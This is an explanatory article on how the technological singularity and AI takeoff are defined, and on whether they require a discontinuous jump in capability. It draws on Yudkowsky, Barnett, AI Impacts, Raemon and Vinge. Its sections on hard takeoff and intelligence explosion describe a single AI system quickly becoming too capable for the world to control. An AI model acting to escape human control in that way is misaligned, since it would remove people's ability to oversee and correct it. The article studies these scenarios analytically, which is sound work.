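# Definitions of the technological singularity and AI takeoff, and whether they require a sudden jump in capability

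## What "singularity" and "takeoff" refer to, and what a definition must specify

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition, driven by greater-than-human intelligence or by runaway technical progress, after which human affairs would be radically different. AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to overwhelming capability or influence. Both words began as metaphors, and authors have since defined them in terms of quite different things, including machine abilities, economic growth, the pace of research and the limits of human foresight.

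Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a singularity or a takeoff is coming, because they define the terms differently. Suppose both expect AI to match people at all intellectual work in 2030 and to become powerful enough to decide the fate of civilization by 2035, with no break in the trend of earlier years. Both also expect the world economy never to grow faster than 10 percent a year. This is a takeoff under the definition in *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, because AI goes from roughly human level to a superintelligence able to control civilization's future. But it is "no takeoff" under a growth-based usage that the researcher Matthew Barnett (2020) records in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, because growth stays well below about 30 percent a year.

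Some of the public argument in 2026 is about what the word "singularity" means. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed the world "in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December, although AI had not grown weaker, he placed it "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses the word to mean that AI speeds up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, reserves it for "a step beyond AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a machine that can do anything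 an expert can and much more, and finds the idea that AI has passed that point laughable. Clark and Marcus could both be right, because they define the word differently. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth mixes an objection about AI, that current models are poor at common sense, with one about the word, that a singularity has "got to be good at everything and change everything".

### How the two words relate

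"Singularity" is the older term. In mathematics it can mean a point at which a function goes to infinity, and physicists use it for the center of a black hole. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, futurists came to use the word for a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and its meaning later drifted back to infinities. Both senses were in use by November 1996, when *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, noted that some members meant a literally infinite rate of progress and others meant an event horizon in history.

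By September 1998, messages on the same list used "takeoff" for the way a singularity arrives. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, divided possible futures into no singularity (or none anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. That month Yudkowsky, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, expected a "relatively long takeoff time" if the singularity came through enhanced human brains, because technology would first have to improve the brains that would then improve technology.

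Ten years later, in *Better word than "singularity"*, the blogger Brad Templeton (2008) proposed replacing "singularity" with "The Takeoff". He objected that "singularity" misleads anyone with mathematical training, because Vinge's singularity is neither a discontinuity at a point nor a curve running to infinity. He liked "The Takeoff" partly because it suggests "a sudden acceleration", and readers may take the word to imply suddenness even when an author's definition does not.

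Today "singularity" mostly refers to the outcome or the whole transition, and "takeoff" to the passage to it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) arranges the terms in a causal chain: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the end state. AISafety.info, an introductory site, instead describes the terms as overlapping and notes that AI alignment researchers have largely stopped saying "singularity". The heads of AI companies, however, have started using the word again. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman uses both terms, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit".

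### Basic terms

Human-level AI, which many authors call AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Zhang and colleagues describe a strong form, in which the system improves its own capacity to improve, and they find no deployed system that has convincingly reached it. So recursive self-improvement is already happening by Ord's definition but not yet by the stricter one. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by recursive self-improvement.

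The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it rises per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. In exponential growth, the rate stays constant. If $A$ is the quantity, $A_0$ its starting value and $k$ the rate, then $\dot{A} = kA$, which gives $A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$ and a constant doubling time of $\ln 2 / k$. An economy doubles in about 35 years if it grows 2 percent a year, and in about 2.6 years if it grows 30 percent a year.

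Definitions sometimes use "exponential" in its everyday sense of "very fast". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as a chain in which each AI system builds a stronger successor, with each step faster and more effective than the last, resulting in "exponential growth". But if each generation brings a larger proportional gain in less time, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and growth is faster than exponential.

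### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorts the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought, each with a "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

Accelerating change is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

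The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that because human brains have produced all progress so far, the future will become different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. The strong form of this claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, since predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being as smart as that mind.

The intelligence explosion school, which includes Yudkowsky and the statistician I. J. Good, starts from a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that increases intelligence. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. If the average were below one, the chain would die out. At an average of 0.9, for example, a single improvement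 would lead to a total of about ten, including itself.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other strong claims. Nobody can make such a prediction on the event horizon view, and progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts on the intelligence explosion view. Yudkowsky was a party to this dispute, and the strong claim assigned to Vinge looks overstated. In the 1998 message, Vinge called progress after superhuman intelligence "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which is much weaker than calling it unpredictable, and he happily speculated about it.

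The schools also differ on whether the change must be sudden. Smooth curves rule out a jump in capability. The event horizon is a break in what people can understand, and a gradual rise in machine intelligence could cause it. Only the strong claim about the feedback loop comes close to requiring an abrupt change, but Yudkowsky does not say how far the surge he describes must depart from the earlier trend.

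### Barnett's catalogue of takeoffs

"Takeoff" also came to have several meanings. Barnett noticed that people would argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff and, when pressed, turn out to mean something unexpected. The resulting catalogue has about a dozen entries. Its umbrella definition, "the dynamics of the world associated with the development of powerful artificial intelligence", is broad enough to cover them all, but it excludes almost nothing.

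Several definitions of takeoff concern its duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The researcher Tobias Baumann instead asks how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of economic activity, and allows time to be measured by the pace of economic or social change.

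Other definitions concern whether one system or project gets far ahead of the rest. In the "foom" or hard takeoff that Yudkowsky defended, a single system quickly becomes too capable for the world to control. The economist Robin Hanson denies that one project will pull so far ahead. Barnett lists Hanson's position as a "slow" takeoff, and puts "slow" in quotation marks because Hanson also argues that economic output could come to double within months. The engineer Eric Drexler expects many specialized AI services, and treats self-improvement as something the whole economy already does to some degree.

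Other definitions concern how progress unfolds over time. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly matches what past progress would have led one to expect. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a "no takeoff" scenario, economic growth never reaches very high rates. Barnett considers this scenario compatible with superintelligent computers.

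These entries use the labels inconsistently. A spread-out transition that takes two years from human-level AI to superintelligence is "slow" in Hanson's sense and "moderate" in Bostrom's. One forum essay criticizes the terminology in its title, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*.

### What a definition must fix

Most of this confusion would go away if each author stated which quantity changes, what pattern it must show, over what time window, and what consequence must follow.

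A definition can easily leave unclear which quantity is supposed to surge. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) connects this claim to Stripe's figures on new business, in which incorporations through one product more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year. Clark's evidence is AI's work in mathematics, biology and robotics, which could surge independently of new business.

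The pattern may be a jump (an advance far above what past progress would have predicted), a change of pace (a lasting rise in the rate of progress), or a level reached by any route. A plain exponential curve has neither a jump nor a change of pace. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Seth makes the same observation about exponentials and concludes that feeling we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. Seth's view is the better one, because every point on an exponential curve looks alike from where one stands. The curve alone therefore cannot show when a singularity happens, and a definition based on it must also specify a level to be reached.

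The measured length of a takeoff depends on which start and end points are chosen. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the classic measure of takeoff speed runs from AGI to superintelligence and that both terms are vague. Suppose two people expect the same systems in the same years, ending with superintelligence in 2035. If one calls a 2027 system AGI and the other applies the term only to a 2033 system, the first reports an eight-year takeoff and the second a two-year one. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by outcomes in the world, such as how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, still measures capability but specifies both endpoints. His takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive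 tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could readily automate 100 percent.

A definition must also specify what follows from the singularity. Yudkowsky recalls an old Extropian definition of the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow, and objects that nothing interesting follows from it. His objection holds, as economic growth illustrates. Barnett mentions that growth has slowed since the 1960s, so anyone who measured development by growth and expected no later surge would have to conclude that the singularity happened around then without anyone noticing.

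Filling in these four blanks is different from forecasting. A necessary condition must be met for the word to apply. A usual accompaniment is something an author expects to occur with the event in most cases, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Authors in this field often expect a jump and write about it at length without making it a condition. In his 1993 essay, which Live Science quotes, Vinge wrote that the singularity would "probably" arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution. The word "probably" marks this as a forecast, and his later list left room for a soft takeoff. If the singularity had arrived slowly, the forecast would have been wrong, but the event would still have been a singularity. Recursive self-improvement is likewise not a condition of hard takeoff. Yudkowsky long offered it as the cause, then came to think that ordinary improvement of AI by people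 might produce large enough leaps first, and he did not have to change the meaning of "hard takeoff". One can test any definition by imagining the event happening gradually and asking whether its author would still use the word.

The phrase "AI passes human level" often serves as a definition, and it leaves most of the blanks open.

| | The bare phrase | One way to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unclear: test scores, range of jobs, speed of work | Share of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2022, that AI could readily automate |
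| Pattern | A level reached | The share reaches 100 percent, by any path |
| Time window | None | Within five years of the share passing 20 percent |
| Consequence | None | AI does most of the work of scientific research |

The quantity and the two end points are Davidson's, while the five years and the consequence are arbitrary choices for the example. This definition does not require a jump. A share that climbs evenly from 20 to 100 percent over five years meets it, and so does one that stays at 30 percent for four years and then rises to 100 percent in a week. To require a jump, the pattern would have to change, for instance to a sudden rise in the share by as much as the earlier trend would have raised it in ten years. Shortening the window to one year would not be enough, because progress can be fast enough to cover the distance in a year and still follow its earlier trend. Someone who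 firmly expects a jump can use the definition in the table unchanged and state the jump as a forecast.

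## What counts as a discontinuity in capability

Whether a singularity or a takeoff could happen gradually depends on what "gradually" rules out. Writers on AI use "discontinuity" to mean at least five different things, any one of which can occur without the others.

In mathematics, a function is discontinuous where its value jumps from one level to another. A score that climbs from 10 to 10,000 within an hour, passing through every value between, is continuous. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that a continuous function can describe even a hard takeoff, so "continuous takeoff" has to mean something other than mathematical continuity. The mathematical definition of a discontinuity also includes trivial changes, such as the number of chess programs on sale going from 40 to 41. Ord observes that self-improvement moves in discrete steps because each round of the loop takes time, much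 as the feedback from a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. Such progress is mathematically discontinuous however small the steps are.

Some writers use "discontinuity" to mean a jump above the trend, and nuclear weapons are a clear case. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

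Others mean a change in the rate of progress, as in the land speed record. The record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. These figures come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, Grace's group, which studies past technologies for clues about AI. The group found that the new records came in quick succession, but that none was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

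A threshold effect is a large change in consequences that comes from a small gain in capability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of boats, which may improve steadily until one can reach the next island. If the island is 50 miles away, increasing a boat's range from 49 to 51 miles opens a trade route.

Finally, people can suddenly release or adopt a capability that has built up gradually. When Apple releases an update to its OSX operating system, the number of people using that version jumps, but AI Impacts knows of no natural measure of an operating system's performance that does the same. Similarly, if an AI company gradually improved a model in private for two years and then released it, outsiders would see a leap, but a graph of the company's best model at each date would show none.

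One kind of discontinuity can cause another. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft could not make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by their first nonstop crossing in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than a century's worth of progress because steadily improving aircraft had passed a range threshold, although aircraft speed itself had made no such jump.

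### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts says that a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above an extrapolation of past progress. It measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. This sense of "jump" matters most in the takeoff debate, and Barnett defined continuous takeoff as its opposite.

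AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. The researchers choose a measure and collect its record values. For each new record, they judge which stretch of earlier values forms the current trend, and whether that trend is linear or exponential. They take the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch, calculate how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years it actually took. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

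They call a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". They call a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, since a point far from a line through sparse or noisy data is not very surprising. Because they subtract the elapsed time, catching up does not count. If a century passes without progress and then a century's expected progress arrives at once, the jump is zero. The group also excludes measures that start from zero, because the first Xootr scooter would otherwise be an infinitely large jump in the number of Xootr scooters.

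The answer depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Take a score that has doubled every year, from 8 last year to 16 now, when a single advance lifts it to 256. Against the exponential trend the advance is worth

$$\log_2 \frac{256}{16} = 4 \text{ years},$$

and against a straight line that continues last year's gain of 8 it is worth

$$\frac{256 - 16}{8} = 30 \text{ years}.$$

A straight line drawn from four years ago, when the score was 1, rises by an average of 3.75 a year, which makes the same advance equal to 64 years of progress. So the event falls well short of a substantial jump on the exponential baseline but easily qualifies as one on the other two. The exponential is plainly the right choice here because the score has doubled every year. With only three or four scattered data points, the choice of baseline would be a guess.

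For explosives, exponential and linear extrapolation give very different answers. The rise from half of TNT's power to twice its power is two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that rate, the step from 2 to 4,500 times TNT's power, about 11 more doublings, would have taken some 5,600 years, which is close to AI Impacts' own figure of about 7,000. Linear extrapolation gives about three million years for the same step.

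Measuring in years also makes jumps look smaller in fields that move fast. If a score doubles every three months, it grows about a trillionfold in ten years, and a sudden thousandfold leap equals only two and a half years of progress. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that made important progress in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the previous two years of contest results. That finding is compatible with a very large leap, so a threshold of one or two years would be better when applying the method to AI.

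### How the choice of scale matters

The same progress in chess AI can accurately be called linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, which is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its strength grows exponentially, by about a third every year.

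If this program suddenly gains 400 points, the jump equals eight years of progress on the Elo scale. It also equals eight years on the scale of playing strength if the baseline is exponential, because taking logarithms turns an exponential curve into a straight line. But if someone extends last year's gain in strength along a straight line, the jump equals 36 years. Changing the scale is therefore harmless as long as the baseline changes with it, but problems arise when people draw a straight line out of habit, whatever the scale.

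There is no agreed scale for AI capability in general, and Ord points out that progress may show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another. For example, a score that grows as $t^{10}$ gains more every year, while its logarithm, $10 \log t$, gains less every year. A claim that AI progress is speeding up can therefore depend entirely on how the score was defined, and some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. A sudden jump is more robust evidence than a gradual upward curve, because smoothly rescaling the score can change the size of a jump but cannot remove it.

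On the Elo scale, the history of computer chess is smooth. AI Impacts found that the rating of the best program never jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018. One of its pages lists the largest departure as a little over five years, in 2007, while Grace remarks that the record is so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

### What the historical study found

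For its main study, AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found at least one jump of ten or more years' progress in 20 of the trends, and at least one of a hundred or more years' progress in 15. Many of these jumps were in trends that were already erratic. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a hundred years' progress.

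These proportions overstate how often technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The group describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was one of the ten events. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. For a message of 140 characters, the cable was a jump of 2,085 years. But it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The size of the jump therefore depends on the message length chosen, which is a separate choice from how to extrapolate the trend.

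The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which she uses as a proxy for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve reached infinity about that many years later, so no ship of any size could have been much further ahead of it. Actual ship sizes did not follow the curve upward, and by many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

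Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those such a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, physicists found a material that could conduct electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin. This raised the highest known temperature for the effect by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the jump it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. The *Great Eastern* and the Egyptian pyramids are both reasons for caution. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres, then went from the 62.5 metres of the Pyramid of Djoser to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four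 thousand years after that.

### Jumps near human-level AI

The arguments AI Impacts has examined do not persuade it that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it considers the question open. The most recent AI system it discusses is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, so its assessment does not account for modern language models.

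One argument for a discontinuity is that people are vastly more successful than other hominids, though little evolutionary time separates them, which suggests that the returns to intelligence rise sharply near the human level. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the things people are unusually good at, such as science, and that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brainpower. Yudkowsky, in comments collected in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, did not see why the first reply should count against the fact that hominids got better at science so quickly. The disagreement depends on whether evolution selected steadily for intelligence. If it did, and success still came suddenly, there is probably a threshold. If selection for intelligence became stronger, the sudden gain reflects that change, and AI developers, who have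 been aiming at intelligence all along, should not expect a similar jump.

Other arguments for a jump appeal to features of software. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple idea, so that whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps have remained rare. Another is that the first human-level system could cause a jump because its owners can immediately run a great many copies. But audio player software can also be copied this way, and a new player mostly replaces slightly worse ones already on every computer. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it does not create one by itself.

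The group answers the threshold argument by pointing out that people will spend more to cross a valuable threshold. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under, and current guns reach 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to develop the faster gun. Buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so the speed of guns leaps while value for money barely changes. By the same reasoning, if AI has a valuable threshold, the jump may show up more in technical scores than in economic value. This argument only works when people can foresee the threshold and can cross it by spending more. Nuclear weapons fit it in part, because they were a huge jump in explosive power and no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness. But Grace notes that people seem not to have understood that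 they were possible until they were already well worth a massive effort.

AI Impacts does not consider an intelligence explosion strictly a discontinuity, because each step of the feedback loop would be only a little faster than the last, even if the whole process looked like a jump from outside. It also doubts that the loop would run away, since feedback loops are common and very few come to dominate the world.

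Most of these replies assume that if the proposed mechanism caused jumps, jumps would be common elsewhere. The later historical study weakened that premise. AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote the replies, and it went on to find 63 events that produced them, 15 of which were robust. How likely this makes a jump to human-level AI depends on whether one counts jumps per year or their share of progress. Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which makes one in any given decade very unlikely, but they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend. The second figure fits better because the question is whether AI reaches human level in a jump, whatever the year. That figure is still on the high side, given how AI Impacts chose its trends, and neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump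 of even ten years.

### Speed and continuity

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats speed and continuity as separate properties because a takeoff can be fast without a jump or slow with one. A hypothetical score can illustrate all four combinations. Human-level AI scores 100 and superintelligence scores 25,600, which is eight doublings higher. In this example, a takeoff is slow if it takes ten years or more and fast if it takes two years or less.

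| | No jump | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The score has always doubled every three years and continues to do so. Takeoff lasts 24 years. | The score doubles every three years, except that one advance at human level multiplies it by 16, worth 12 years of progress. The other four doublings take 12 years. |
| Fast | The score has always doubled every three months and continues to do so. Takeoff lasts 2 years. | The score doubles every three years up to human level. One advance then multiplies it by 256 in a week, worth 24 years of progress. |

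Several well-known forecasts describe a fast takeoff without a jump in capability. Davidson's model predicts that going from 20 to 100 percent automation will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a scenario in which software improvements alone make AI extremely powerful very quickly, and it explicitly does not rely on any jump in capability.

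*More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* separates two meanings of speed, the steepness of the progress curve and the time that passes. Steep progress can still take decades if superintelligence lies far above human level. CeSIA blurs this distinction a little by associating slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with growth whose rate keeps rising. Exponential growth can also be fast, as when a score doubles every week.

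People can sometimes see a jump coming, although CeSIA also describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, cut weapon delivery time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. A missile that coasts unpowered across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace argues that because rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds, anyone watching both trends could have forecast that delivery speeds would jump once rockets could go that far. Conversely, smooth progress can be hard to predict if the rate of new ideas varies a lot from year to year.

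### When the "slow" takeoff is the faster one

Many people say "slow takeoff" when they mean a takeoff without a jump. The LessWrong writer Raemon complains about this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. He traces the confusion to Christiano, who popularized the term and happened to expect both smoother progress and a later arrival of advanced AI.

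Raemon goes further and argues that a smooth takeoff will probably get to superintelligence sooner, because AI helps to build better AI all along the way. In a sharp takeoff, people make little serious use of AI in AI research until near the end. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years of research away at the pace of human researchers. In the sharp case, people do the first 19 years of work unaided and AI finishes the rest in a week, so superintelligence arrives after about 19 years. In the smooth case, people do the first 5 years of work unaided, the next 5 go at twice the human pace with AI's help, and the last 10 go at five times the human pace. These stages take 5, 2.5 and 2 years, so superintelligence arrives after nine and a half years. The smooth takeoff lasts four and a half years instead of a week, but it ends almost a decade earlier.

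This comparison assumes that both paths require the same amount of research. Many people expect a sharp takeoff because they think a single insight could make most of the remaining work unnecessary, in which case the sharp takeoff might well come first. Raemon's point about the word "slow" holds in either case. A government official who hears that experts expect a "slow" takeoff will think there is plenty of time, which the experts' view does not imply.

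Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". Some who replied thought these words left out what they cared about most, which was the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI far beyond human ability. One imagined that superintelligence takes $10^{34}$ computing operations to train and that the first transformative AI takes $3 \times 10^{33}$, about a third as many. Both might be decades away and yet arrive only a year apart, without any jump. Another pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Naming the unit, as in "a months-long takeoff", would avoid most of these problems. It is the best of the proposals because it also leaves open whether there is a jump.

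People who expect a jump in capability and people who expect continuity both expect very rapid progress once AI is well past human level. According to a reply to Raemon, Christiano agrees that an abrupt final phase will come, but expects the world to have become strange and fast-moving before then. The two groups mainly disagree about how much happens before AI reaches human level. Those who expect a jump think that self-improvement needs some critical level of ability, as a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass, and that AI just below that level contributes little. Those who expect continuity think that AI will speed up research slightly, then a good deal, and then enormously.

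AI has already contributed modestly to its own development. Ord's examples are a more efficient method of multiplying matrices and help with writing code for new systems. This fits the view that progress is continuous before AI reaches human level, although a threshold could still lie further ahead. The dispute matters in practice because, as CeSIA notes, continuous progress would let developers test their safety measures on systems only slightly weaker than the ones they worry about. After a large jump, developers would have no similar earlier system to learn from.

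### Which past counts

Any definition of continuous takeoff that extrapolates from the past, as Barnett's does, must account for breaks in past trends. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* acknowledges that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. But someone who saw history as a series of ever faster modes of economic growth could have regarded it as the next step in that pattern.

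Book production in Western Europe is a smaller example. Output doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. A forecaster relying on the old trend would have expected output to double over the next 104 years, but at the new pace it would grow more than fivefold. It would then be almost 150 years ahead of the old trend, even if no single advance had been a jump. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first decades of printing would have expected this growth.

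The same choice arises with AI. If AI makes technology advance many times faster than it does today, the change will break sharply from the trend of the past fifty years but may continue the trend of the past ten thousand. AI Impacts updates its baseline over time, generally starting a new trend at the third point when growth seems to have entered a faster period. Under this rule, a takeoff that permanently multiplied the pace of progress by a hundred could register as a discontinuity only at its very beginning, because the faster pace would then become the baseline.

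## The singularity as a break in human history

Several definitions describe a break in human affairs, or in people's ability to foresee them, and say little about how machine capability has to rise. The earliest comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died in 1957. Ulam, a friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue".

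The computer scientist Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls this von Neumann's forecast and the canonical definition of the term. Both descriptions are too strong, because Ulam was summarizing a conversation, did not separate von Neumann's remarks from his own, and reported only how things appeared. Just before this passage, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity's interests may change and that curiosity about science may cease, which suggests that the two men were thinking about what people do and care about. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in either passage.

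"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the mathematics of complex numbers. The function $1/z$ has an ordinary singularity at zero, because its size grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero from any direction. The function $e^{1/z}$ has an essential singularity there. It grows without limit if $z$ approaches zero through the positive numbers, shrinks to zero if $z$ approaches through the negative numbers, and circles without settling if $z$ approaches along the imaginary axis. Ulam doesn't indicate whether either man meant the phrase technically. If they did, it better describes a future that nobody can extrapolate than one in which something becomes infinite.

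Read as a definition, the remark requires fast technical change and a transformed way of life, but not a jump in capability. It doesn't specify how much has to change, so the Industrial Revolution might also qualify, since human affairs as a farmer of 1750 knew them arguably did not continue past it.

### Vinge's definition

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. *Singularity*, an entry in a historical dictionary of science fiction, reproduces the passage. In it, Vinge added a cause for the break in history. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As part of his evidence, he wrote that science fiction writers who wanted to set a story more than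 a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era, roughly the period in which human minds drive progress, would end shortly afterward. He named four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People could become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

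Only one of these routes is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, an increase in intelligence. By that standard, intelligence amplification has no obvious starting date and can proceed by very small steps.

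He based his view that prediction fails on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can imagine the results of different actions, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded".

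The claim that people could not understand the world after the Singularity depends mostly on minds that differ from ours in quality, not just speed. Vinge called this "strong superhumanity" and believed it was the better guide to what that world would be like. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity." Running a million times faster than ours, such a mind would get through a year of thought in about half a minute, but its thoughts would still be of a human kind. Vinge similarly doubted that a thousand years of dog thought, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

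Vinge's 1993 essay is not quite consistent about what is essential to the Singularity. In one place he calls superhumanity its essence, and contrasts this with von Neumann, who "is still thinking of normal progress". In another he says the essence is "the intellectual runaway", which sounds much more like a fast, self-reinforcing process. If the runaway were essential, superhuman minds that developed slowly and then stopped improving would not amount to a Singularity.

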